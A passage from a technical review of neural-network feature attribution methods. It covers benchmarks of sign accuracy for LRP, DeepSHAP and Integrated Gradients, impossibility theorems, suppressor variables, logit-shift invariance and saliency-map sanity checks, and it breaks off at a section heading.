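The other methods may be more accurate about the network than 0.8 suggests. Occlusion sets one cell to zero and records how the network's output changes, so it directly measures what the network does with that cell. If the network had learned F exactly, occlusion would have a correlation of 1. Its correlation is 0.8 because the network differs from F, even though it predicts F almost perfectly. Neighbouring cells have similar temperatures, so a network can give one cell some of its neighbour's contribution and hardly lose accuracy. The linear regression had the same problem. Gradient times input explains a linear model exactly, yet its scores for the regression had an average correlation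 of only 0.55 with the truth, because the model was wrong.

A sum of separate effects is also an easy case because it has no interactions between inputs. Such interactions made the frames' score negative in the workshop example.

LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 failed even on this easy task. It gave all cells the sign of the prediction, so a map with a positive prediction had no negative scores at all. In one such map, the Atlantic had lowered the output, but the method highlighted the whole ocean as positive evidence. When the researchers applied the rule to a linear model, it returned only the features with positive contributions. A small example shows how hidden units can change this. Let the output be

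w + ReLU(x) − ReLU(3x)

with w = 5 and x = 1. The output is 3, and without x it would be 5, so x contributes −2. The rule ignores the route through the second ReLU and follows the one through the first, which gives x a score of +0.5. Deep Taylor Decomposition behaved in the same way, and returned nothing when the prediction was negative.

### DeepSHAP on circles and squares

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), a follow-up to that benchmark, adds DeepSHAP and uses a convolutional network. Each picture contains circles and squares, and the network decides which kind covers more pixels. After training on 450,000 pictures, it was right on slightly more than 99% of new ones. For the answer "squares", the ground-truth attribution relative to a blank picture is positive for every pixel of a square, negative for every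 pixel of a circle and zero elsewhere.

| Method | Correlation with the ground truth | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, composite rule | 0.8–0.9 | Kept |
| LRP, composite rule with a flat first layer | about 0.7 | Kept, but coarse |
| DeepSHAP | 0.5–0.6 | Kept, but noisy |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | 0.5–0.6 | Kept, but noisy |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.1–0.2 | Lost |

These numbers come from a few example pictures. Mamalakis and colleagues write that the composite rule was also best and the α = 1 rule worst across many pictures, but don't give the figures.

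DeepSHAP's maps were mostly positive on one kind of shape and mostly negative on the other, as they should be, but the scores varied from pixel to pixel within a shape. The composite rule avoids this by combining two LRP rules, the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the α = 1 rule in the convolutional layers. The epsilon rule distinguishes positive from negative evidence, and the α = 1 rule carries the sign back unchanged, so a whole square tends to get one sign.

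This suits the ground truth, which gives all pixels of a shape the same value. But that value comes from the task, not the network. The network might recognise a square mainly by its corners, so that the square's pixels contribute unequally, some perhaps negatively. A noisy map could then describe the network better than a smooth one. DeepSHAP's 0.5 to 0.6 is therefore good evidence that it can get the overall direction of a shape right, but we can't tell from it how many individual pixels have the wrong sign.

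The researchers also subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer to keep its predictions the same. This changed pixels inside the shapes from 1 to 0 and blank pixels from 0 to −1. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and most LRP rules then gave the insides of the shapes a score of zero. DeepSHAP's scores hardly changed, because its baselines came from the training data and shifted with it. Integrated Gradients would have kept its original scores with a baseline of −1.

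### One prediction, opposite signs

In *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), the same group varied only the baseline. They trained a network to estimate the global average temperature, with that year's natural fluctuations removed, from a simulated map of one year's temperatures. The network estimated 15.4 °C for the 2022 map, and they explained this estimate with Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP relative to four baselines.

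| Baseline | Network's estimate for the baseline | Scores add up to | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Mostly positive |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Positive over much of the land and the mid-latitude oceans |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Scores are small |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Mostly negative |

The Himalayas, for instance, score clearly positive relative to the nineteenth century and clearly negative relative to the end of the twenty-first. Both signs are reasonable, since the region was warmer in 2022 than in the past and cooler than in the simulated future.

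Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical maps for each baseline. Their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because the true contributions are unknown here. The two methods always agree in a linear model, and Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that the methods agreed here because the task was close to linear and the network was simple, with hidden layers of eight and five units.

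### Counting signs in a chaotic system

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct count of correct signs. It uses the Lorenz system, three equations from 1963 that describe a simplified flow of heated fluid. The system's state is three numbers, x, y and z, and it moves unpredictably between two lobes. A network was trained to forecast the state a short time ahead, and its forecasts explained 99.99% of the variation.

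Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate each number's true effect on each forecast. They checked the sign of the plain gradient against the true slope, the signs of gradient times input and LRP against the slope times the state, and the signs of Integrated Gradients and Shapley values against the slope averaged along a path. They did this at 500 points and left out the smallest quarter of the true effects, where the sign is mostly numerical noise.

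Gradient times input, LRP, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values had the right sign in 90 to 100% of cases when the researchers used the matching reference. When they compared the methods that use a zero baseline with the reference for an average baseline, or the other way round, agreement fell to between 65 and 76%. One likely cause is z, which is always positive in this system. It is therefore always above zero, but it is often below its own average, and then the two baselines call for opposite signs. (With only three inputs, the researchers could compute exact Shapley values, so these figures don't test DeepSHAP's approximation.)

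As in the ocean benchmark, a wrong sign can come from what the network learned rather than from the attribution method. The scores agreed worst with the equations inside the lobes, where the forecasts were better. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong slopes. Near the centre, small errors grow quickly, so a network has to get the slopes roughly right to forecast at all.

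When one input causes another, the true sign can also depend on whether the score is meant to describe the network or the system that produces its inputs. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) compares scores with causal effects in simulated systems of 100 to 1,000 features, where changing one feature can change others. Suppose x₁ causes x₂ so that the two are always equal, and a network computes 3x₂ − x₁. Raising x₁ by 1 in the system also raises x₂ by 1, so the output rises by 2, even though the network gives x₁ a weight of −1. A negative score for x₁ is therefore correct for the network but has the wrong sign for the effect of raising x₁ in the system.

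### Removing positive and negative features

Chen and colleagues tested DeepSHAP's signs without knowing the correct ones. Their model classified handwritten digits as zero or nonzero by passing features from a convolutional network to an ensemble of decision trees. They replaced the 10% of pixels with the strongest positive scores, which should lower the model's output if the signs are right, and separately the 10% with the strongest negative scores, which should raise it.

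On the two tests together, DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME, and about as well as IME, a much slower method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. Another test, on a series of credit models, replaced the five most positive or most negative of 22 features, and DeepSHAP was again competitive with the best methods.

This is evidence that the strongest scores tend to have the right sign, but it is weaker than a comparison with ground truth. A digit has 784 pixels, so each test replaces 78 of them. Suppose 60 of those 78 each raise the output by 1, and the other 18 each lower it by 1 but wrongly have positive scores. Replacing all 78 lowers the output by 42, so the scores pass the test even though almost a quarter of the signs are wrong. Neither test covers the other 80% of the pixels. The altered digits may also be unlike the model's training data, a problem that affects all removal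 tests.

The result also depends on what replaces a feature. In their mortality example, the researchers replaced older men's features with that group's average values. Scores relative to a group of similar age and sex did substantially better on both the positive and the negative test than scores relative to the general population. Both sets of scores used the same network and attribution method, so the advantage came entirely from the baseline.

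### SHAP scores inside a language model

Evidence from text is more recent and less encouraging. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal activity as 32,768 features, most of them inactive at any moment. They then trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive or negative, and computed SHAP scores for the probes' outputs.

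The study explained its linear probe with SHAP's LinearExplainer, which gives exact Shapley values without backpropagation. It used DeepSHAP for the other probe, a network with one hidden layer and 116 input features, so only that probe's results test a gradient-based approximation.

To check the scores, they switched off one feature at a time in 100 sentences and measured how much this changed the difference between GPT-2's logits for "wonderful" and "awful" ("wonderful" minus "awful"). They compared each change with the feature's score in the same sentence (the local score) and with its average score over 2,000 sentences. Many features with high average scores were inactive in the sentence being tested, so switching them off did nothing. This made local scores look far better than average scores at ranking features by importance, so the table gives the rank correlations for active features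 only.

| Probe | What is compared | Local score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Importance | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear | Direction | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | Importance | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neural network | Direction | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Local scores were no better than average scores for importance with the linear probe, and worse with the neural one. They were still better for direction with both probes, but correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 are very low, and the gap is wide mainly because the average scores performed so poorly.

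The formula for the linear probe suggests why. A feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 test sentences and its mean in the 100 baseline sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of this difference are mostly due to chance. The negative correlations may come from the way the features were selected. The largest chance differences probably arise when a few strong activations land among the 100 baseline sentences, which makes the difference negative and gives the score the opposite sign from the weight. In a separate test, the researchers increased each feature's activation instead of switching it off. The linear probe's weights then had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect, while the average SHAP scores had almost no correlation with it.

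The low local correlations don't show that DeepSHAP gets signs wrong either. They were just as low for the linear probe, whose Shapley values are exact. SHAP explained the probes, but the test measured GPT-2, and a probe can detect sentiment through features that GPT-2 uses differently or not at all. The measurement was also unreliable about direction. Deleting a sentiment word moved the difference between the two logits the expected way in only 77% of cases, and adding a sentiment clause did so in only 70%.

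### In genomics, is the score wrong or the model?

Genomics has an advantage over photographs and film reviews because laboratories can change one letter of a DNA sequence and measure the effect. Networks in this field predict, for example, how strongly a stretch of DNA activates a gene. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) describes attribution as a natural way to estimate the effects of single-letter mutations and so help prioritise variants linked to disease, a use that requires the right sign.

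Suppose an attribution score implies that a mutation will lower a gene's activity, but a laboratory experiment shows that the mutation raises it. Applying the mutation to the network's input shows whether the attribution or the network is wrong. If the network's output rises, its prediction matches the experiment and the attribution has the wrong sign. If the output falls, the attribution has the right sign for the network, but the network mispredicts the mutation's effect.

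Researchers often make only one of these comparisons. *EvoAug*, which presents a method for training genomic networks, compares the laboratory-measured effects of single-letter changes in 15 regulatory elements with the change in the network's output when the same letter is changed. This tests how well the network predicts the measured effects, but it doesn't test the paper's attribution maps.

Simulated mutations also have limits. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* describes a common version that tries all three alternative letters at a position and records the largest drop in the output. If the three changes move the output by +2, +1 and −0.1, the recorded drop is 0.1, and the original letter appears slightly helpful even though two of the three alternatives raise the output substantially. Simulated mutations also miss redundant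 motifs, for the same reason that removing one input at a time failed in the saturation example.

Gradient times input can also give the wrong sign in networks that read DNA. Each position has four inputs, one per letter, with the letter present set to 1 and the others to 0. Suppose a sequence has an A at a position where the gradients are 0.3 for A, 0.6 for C, 0.9 for G and 0.6 for T. Gradient times input gives the A a score of +0.3, even though replacing it with any other letter would, to a first approximation, raise the output. Subtracting the average of the four gradients, 0.6, changes the score to −0.3, which is the right sign for the effect of having an A rather than another letter.

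Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, planted artificial genetic variants with known effects among more than half a million real ones. They trained networks to predict the height of about 300,000 people and tested four methods, including DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. They scored how well each method found the variants, using recall, precision and stability. Because the planted effects are known, the same design could also be used to check the signs.

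Biologists sometimes look only at positive attributions. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* uses DeepLIFT with 20 shuffled copies of each sequence as baselines, and keeps motifs with a score above 0.01. This filter would exclude a motif that strongly lowers the prediction, such as the binding site of a protein that switches a gene off.

### Which conditions go with correct signs?

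Some of these experiments changed one condition and kept the network or the method the same, so we can compare how much each condition matters.

| Task | What changed | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean temperatures | Plain gradient replaced by gradient times input | Correlation about 0 | Correlation about 0.8 |
| Circles and squares | α = 1 rule limited to the convolutional layers | Correlation 0.1–0.2 | Correlation 0.8–0.9 |
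| Ocean temperatures | Linear regression replaced by a more accurate network | Correlation about 0.55 | Correlation about 0.8 |
| Lorenz system | Reference matched to the method's type of baseline | 65–76% of signs | 90–100% of signs |

All of these differences are larger than the near-zero differences between gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP on the same task. For getting correct signs, the choice among these three methods seems to matter less than whether one measures a slope or a contribution, and against what baseline. DeepSHAP's mixed-up signs on the colour-counting network, where the baseline was unsuitable, are at least compatible with this.

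But the methods may have agreed only because the tasks were easy. The ocean function is a pure sum, the global temperature task is nearly linear, and the areas of circles and squares add up. Attribution is harder when inputs interact. In Shrikumar and colleagues' DNA task, for example, the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients failed to give some strong motif matches a positive score. The Lorenz system has interactions too, but Higgs and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for it. None of the newer studies measures how often DeepSHAP gets the sign right in a trained network whose inputs interact strongly, where its approximation is most likely to fail.

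## What can be proved about reading direction from a score?

Suppose two models predict how much a patient improves on a dose t of a drug:

f(t) = t

g(t) = 4t − 3t²

The patient took a dose of 1, and the baseline is a dose of 0. Both models predict 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual dose. Since the dose is the only feature, every complete method gives it a score of +1 in both models. But a slightly higher dose would raise f's prediction and lower g's, which peaks at a dose of ⅔ and then falls. At t = 1.1, f predicts 1.1 and g predicts 0.77.

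Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether a higher dose would help. The slope at t = 1 answers that question but leaves open whether the drug helped at all, as the function h(t) = 2t² − 3t shows:

| Model | Score relative to a dose of 0 | Slope at a dose of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f(t) = t | +1 | +1 |
| g(t) = 4t − 3t² | +1 | −2 |
| h(t) = 2t² − 3t | −1 | +1 |

### The impossibility theorem

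Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). They showed that methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can fail to improve on random guessing when someone uses the scores to infer how a model behaves near an input. The theorem requires a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy according to the paper's 2022 preprint.

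The argument can be followed in four steps.

1. Choose an input x, a baseline x′ and a question, such as whether a small increase in feature i would raise the output. The baseline must lie outside the small neighbourhood of x that the question is about.
2. Consider models that add up separate functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … Linearity allows each function to be explained on its own. Feature i then gets the score fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), which Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive from completeness and the dummy axiom.
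3. Draw one version of fᵢ that rises near xᵢ and another that falls. Between the neighbourhood and the baseline, bend each curve until both versions have the same difference between xᵢ and x′ᵢ. They now have the same score.
4. Keep all the other functions the same. The two models have identical attribution maps, so anyone who looks only at the map must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

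The third step needs a class of models rich enough to include curves that change direction. Two ReLUs are enough. The output of the network 2·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − 0.75) also goes from 0 to 1 as the dose t goes from 0 to 1, but it is decreasing at t = 1.

DeepLIFT is not linear in general, but the same argument works for it if the network computes each single-feature function in a separate branch and adds the results. Completeness within each branch then determines the same scores. DeepSHAP averages such scores, so it has the same problem.

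The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of a method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

### How bad is random guessing?

Suppose someone looks at the map that the two models share and answers "it rises" with probability p and "it falls" otherwise. They are right with probability p for the rising model and 1 − p for the falling model. These two success rates add up to 1, as they would if the person tossed a biased coin instead of looking at the map.

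The theorem describes the worst case in a class of models. It doesn't mean that the sign of a score is wrong half the time in the networks people train. A rule that gives the right direction for 95% of those networks would be compatible with the theorem, as long as the rule fails for some network in the class.

How often the sign misleads on average depends on how much the models bend. To get a rough idea, divide the path from baseline to input into k equal pieces and give each piece an independent, normally distributed slope with mean zero. The score has the sign of the average slope, but a small increase follows the slope of the last piece. The correlation between the two is 1/√k, which leads to these rates:

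| Pieces between baseline and input | Score and local slope disagree in sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 47% |

In a trained network, neighbouring pieces probably have similar slopes, so the true rates should be lower for the same number of pieces.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to practical tasks, such as finding which change to an input would alter a decision (algorithmic recourse) and whether a model relies on a spurious feature. They mainly advise defining the task concretely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can work better than many more complex attribution methods. For the drug, this means evaluating g at doses of 0.9, 1 and 1.1. The predictions are 1.17, 1 and 0.77, so a higher dose makes the predicted outcome worse. Testing each of the 30,000 input numbers in a photograph would be slow, but a user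 with a question about one feature only has to test that feature.

### Perhaps the user wants the contribution

One could reply that the score is a correct answer to a different question, whether the drug helped. Both f and g predict no improvement without the drug, so a doctor asking that question should get +1 for both models. The doctor needs the slope only when considering a higher dose.

As this reply explains, the theorem is no reason to discard contributions. But people also use attribution scores to decide what to change. The rejected loan applicant, for example, may change a feature in the wrong direction if she relies on its contribution against a baseline, even if the method has computed that contribution correctly.

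The reply also works best with one feature. When several features interact, a feature's contribution is ambiguous, as in the workshop example, where Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value gave opposite signs to the frames' contribution.

### Perhaps real models are simpler

One could also object that the theorem relies on nonlinear models. In a linear model, the contribution equals the slope times the feature's distance from its baseline value, so the sign of either the contribution or the slope determines the sign of the other, as long as that distance isn't zero.

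If a model is monotone in a feature, meaning that raising the feature never lowers the output, then Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values can't give that feature a negative score when its value is above the baseline. Integrated Gradients averages slopes and the Shapley value averages changes in the output, and all of these are zero or positive.

No such guarantee holds for DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, because its scores depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote the same function in two ways:

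a = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

b = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Since a and b are always equal, a network that computes 0.1x₂ + b − a outputs 0.1x₂. At the input (3, 1) with a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for a, and 2 and −1 for b. For the whole network, x₁ therefore scores +0.5 and x₂ scores −0.4, even though the output doesn't depend on x₁ and rises with x₂. Completeness still holds, because the scores add up to 0.1, the change in output from the baseline. This network is contrived, but it rules out any general proof that DeepLIFT gets the sign right for monotone functions.

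For models between linear and strongly curved, Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved in 2025 how far a score can depart from the slope. If a method is complete and linear and satisfies the dummy axiom, then for any smooth function

score = slope × (input − baseline) + remainder

The remainder is the score the method gives to the function's curved part. For g, the slope part is −2 × 1 = −2 and the remainder is +3, so the score is +1. With some further assumptions, they show that the remainder is at most proportional to the function's greatest curvature M, so it is zero when the function is linear.

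For Integrated Gradients, a simple condition for reading the direction follows from the same idea. A feature's score has the same sign as its slope times its distance from the baseline whenever

|slope at the input| > ½ × M × (distance between the whole input and the baseline)

For g, the left side is 2 and the right side is ½ × 6 × 1 = 3, so the condition fails, as it should. In a photograph with 30,000 numbers between 0 and 1, each about 0.5 away from the baseline, the distance is about 87. The slope would have to be more than 43 times the greatest curvature, which hardly any pixel is likely to achieve. ReLU networks make matters worse because all their bending happens at sharp corners, where M is unlimited. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing the network slightly, but the less one smooths it, the greater the curvature and the weaker the guarantee. (Failing the condition doesn't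 make the sign wrong. It only means that this argument can't show it to be right.)

Simple functions can also cause a different problem for feature attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents an impossibility result that needs only one group of correlated features, and contrasts this with the rich models that Bilodeau and colleagues consider. The product x₁x₂ illustrates the difficulty. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and it falls to 0 if either feature, or both, is set to 0. To predict all of these drops, each feature's score would have to be 1 and the two scores would have to sum to 1, which is impossible. The paper's remedy is to score groups of features together. This example doesn't cause a problem for signs, because any sensible method would give both features a positive score.

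### Would different axioms help?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and the dummy axiom too restrictive and propose a framework that keeps only linearity and a form of stability. Stability here means that if a sequence of functions approaches f everywhere, their scores approach the score of f.

Dropping completeness in this way doesn't make the local direction readable. Subtracting a small, fast wave, 0.001 × sin(10,000(t − 1)), from f(t) = t changes the prediction by at most 0.001 at any dose, but it lowers the slope at t = 1 from 1 to 1 − 10 = −9. The wave can be made even smaller and faster while the slope stays negative. A stable method must eventually give the altered function almost the same score as f, so if f's score is positive, the altered function's score is positive too. A method that is stable in this sense therefore can't always give scores that match the sign of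 the slope.

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that exactly one explanation, the Shapley values, satisfies local accuracy (another name for completeness), missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency. Missingness gives absent features a score of zero. Consistency means, roughly, that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination with the others. For someone who accepts these properties, the proof settles which score to report. It doesn't help with the drug example, where the Shapley value is +1 for both f and g.

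### Suppressor variables

Users often want to use scores to learn about the world as well as the model, for example whether a symptom is a sign of a disease. But a feature can get a large score with a clear sign even though it has nothing to do with the outcome the model predicts.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start with two measurements:

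x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The task is to predict the signal, which is +1 or −1. On its own, x₂ is useless because the noise is independent of the signal. But x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear model gives x₂ a weight of −1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It improves the prediction by removing something irrelevant from another feature.

Wilming and colleagues then work out a more general case, in which the two features have separate but correlated noise. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c, the weights of the best classifier have the ratio

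w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the uninformative suppressor gets a weight slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. With a correlation of −0.8, the ratio is +1.01. The sign of the suppressor's weight therefore depends only on the sign of the correlation between the noise in the two features.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model has to judge the pressure relative to what is normal for the patient's age. If the normal value rises by half a point per year, the model might compute

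risk score = blood pressure − 0.5 × age

When a 70-year-old patient with a blood pressure of 140 is compared to a 50-year-old baseline patient with a pressure of 130, blood pressure scores +10 and age scores −10. A doctor could easily conclude that old age protects against the disease, although age and the disease are unrelated.

Choosing another standard method doesn't solve this. Haufe and colleagues list the gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP among the methods that give nonzero scores to suppressors. This is also true of the version of SHAP that averages over cases resembling the input, though its signs can differ from those of ordinary Shapley values. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the signal is +1 and the noise is 2, so that x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. Relative to the average prediction of 0, ordinary Shapley values are +3 for x₁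 and −2 for x₂. The version based on similar cases gives about +0.998 and +0.002, because x₁ = 3 already makes a signal of +1 nearly certain and x₂ adds only the small remaining certainty.

### Is a suppressor's score an error?

The −2 correctly describes the model, which subtracts x₂ and would have produced 3 instead of 1 if x₂ had been zero. Removing x₂ from the model also makes its predictions worse, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model doesn't use it.

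Haufe and colleagues don't dispute the arithmetic, but they argue that it doesn't serve the purposes of explanation, such as checking a model against expert knowledge, discovering new relationships or choosing a treatment. For these purposes, they say, a method needs the "statistical association property", meaning that it should give a feature a significant nonzero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In one of their examples, x₁ = target − x₂, and the best model computes x₁ + x₂. If x₂ rises in the real world, x₁ falls by the same amount and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits x₂ in the data and leaves x₁ alone.

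The linear activation pattern, which uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, gives the suppressor a score of zero. For x₁ − x₂, the output equals the signal, so the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. This method is better for a scientist who wants to know which measurement carries the signal.

It would be a bad answer for an engineer. Suppose x₁ and x₂ come from two sensors, the signal is −1 and the noise is 2, so the sensors read 1 and 2. The model correctly outputs −1. If the second sensor fails and reads 0, the output becomes +1. An engineer who relied on the covariance might have decided that the second sensor didn't matter.

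The same ambiguity affects fairness audits. Haufe and colleagues point out that a high score for a protected attribute such as gender doesn't prove that the model uses it to predict the target, because the model may only be removing the attribute's influence from other features. A high score is still a reason to investigate, but neither the score nor its sign shows which the model is doing.

### Adding the same function to every logit

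An earlier section showed with a small example that adding the same amount to all logits can change the sign of a score without changing the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state the general argument. Add any function q(x) to every logit:

new logitᵢ(x) = old logitᵢ(x) + q(x)

Adding the same function q(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e to the power of q(x). This factor cancels, so the probabilities and the training loss stay the same. But the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of q, and q can be any function.

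Setting q to −2 × the cat logit makes the new cat logit the negative of the old one. If the logits for cat, dog and rabbit were 2, 1 and 0, they become −2, −3 and −4, and the probabilities are still 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every score for the cat logit changes sign, whether it comes from the gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or exact Shapley values. The network doesn't need extra units. Its last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum, so subtracting twice the cat's weights from the weights of every class is enough. So for any such classifier, there is another of the same size that gives the same probabilities but has all these signs reversed.

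Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a large term shared by all classes. For each training example, the slopes of the loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the classes' weights in the last layer. If these weights start out small and random, their sum stays small, which limits the shared term. Someone who wants to hide what a network does could still add a large one deliberately, but it would cancel out in the difference between two logits.

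The shift doesn't affect gradients of the loss, but these gradients can change greatly while the loss hardly changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, fast wave to the loss, as in the drug example above.

### Why do real gradients look meaningful?

Although logit gradients can be arbitrary, those of trained networks often trace the object in a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this happens because the logits also contain an implicit model of the data. We can read e to the power of a logit as the unnormalised probability of this picture and this class occurring together. The gradient of the cat logit then shows how to change the picture to make it more typical of cats under that model. If the implicit model resembles the real distribution of cat pictures, the gradient will look sensible.

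They tested this idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with an 18-layer ResNet. They trained one version with an extra term that brings the implicit model closer to the data, and another with a term that pushes it away. To check that the terms worked, they generated pictures by following each network's gradients and tested whether a separate classifier assigned them to the intended class.

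| Network | Accuracy on photographs | Generated pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Implicit model closer to the data | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Implicit model further from the data | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the picture's average value and measured how much accuracy remained. The networks with better implicit models stayed the most accurate, and the one with the worst implicit model became the least accurate. This could mean that some networks tolerate altered pictures better than others, so they repeated the test on the standard network alone, using the gradients of all four networks to choose the pixels. The gradients of the network with the improved implicit model, and those of the network with the gradient penalty, identified unimportant pixels for the standard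 network better than its own gradients did.

This casts doubt on reading a gradient map as a description of one particular network, because it suggests that much of what makes the map look convincing is information about the pictures that could be obtained just as well from another network. The test ranks pixels by the size of their gradients, so it doesn't show whether the signs carry over from one network to another. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers. If there is no alternative, they advise using them only with networks trained in one of the two ways that improved the results.

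## Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments suggest that a gradient map can look convincing because of the picture and not the network. If so, a map might look convincing even for a network that has learned nothing. This worry is reasonable, because Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some attribution maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no neural network.

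"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes two tests that need no ground truth. Both destroy what the network has learned and check whether the map changes.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

The first test replaces the trained weights with random numbers. In the main version, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers one after another, from output to input, and compared the new map with the original after each step. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others. They applied both versions to Inception v3, a photo classifier that they randomised in 17 steps, and to small networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

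The second test shuffles the labels of the training data, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trains a new network on them. The network can only memorise the shuffled labels. It gives the assigned label for more than 95% of the training pictures but does no better than guessing on new ones. If a map for a CT scan looked the same whether the network was trained on real or random diagnoses, it couldn't explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

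The researchers measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation between the signed scores
- the same correlation after taking absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average, the variation and the pattern of the scores patch by patch
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe the directions of the edges in each part of a map

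The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, as their maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Training the network on shuffled labels did change the Guided Backpropagation map, but most of the digit still had positive scores.

Part of the weight result came from a programming error. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code kept the maps of both failing methods identical when early layers were randomised. The failure for later layers is real, though. In the paper's experiments, randomising the last layer, which determines the network's answer, did not change Guided Backpropagation's maps.

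### The signs change but the outline stays

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the answer depends on whether the signs of the scores are considered. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3 in steps, starting with the top layers. The outline of a bird remained visible in the maps through several steps, and the rank correlation between absolute scores before and after randomisation stayed high. The correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

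Multiplying by the input explains the difference. Suppose four pixels have brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4, and every gradient is either +1 or −1. The absolute scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 whatever the network has learned, so the correlation between absolute maps is always 1. If randomising the weights gives each gradient a random sign, with + and − equally likely, the correlation between signed maps is zero on average. Real gradients vary in size, which weakens the effect. On handwritten digits, a black background strengthens it, because black pixels have the value 0 and always score 0.

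The surviving outline may not be an error. A black pixel contributes nothing relative to a black baseline in any network, so even exact Shapley values would be zero outside the digit before and after randomisation. The signs and sizes of the scores on the digit reflect what the network has learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, likewise report that Integrated Gradients fails the layer-by-layer test with unsigned maps but passes it with signed ones. They suggest that ignoring signs may have skewed some of the original results. That criticism is only partly fair, since Adebayo and colleagues reported rank correlations for both signed and unsigned maps, and computed SSIM and HOG similarity on photographs without taking absolute values.

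A developer who looks only at absolute scores could therefore mistake a map of a half-random network for a map of the trained one.

### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the picture

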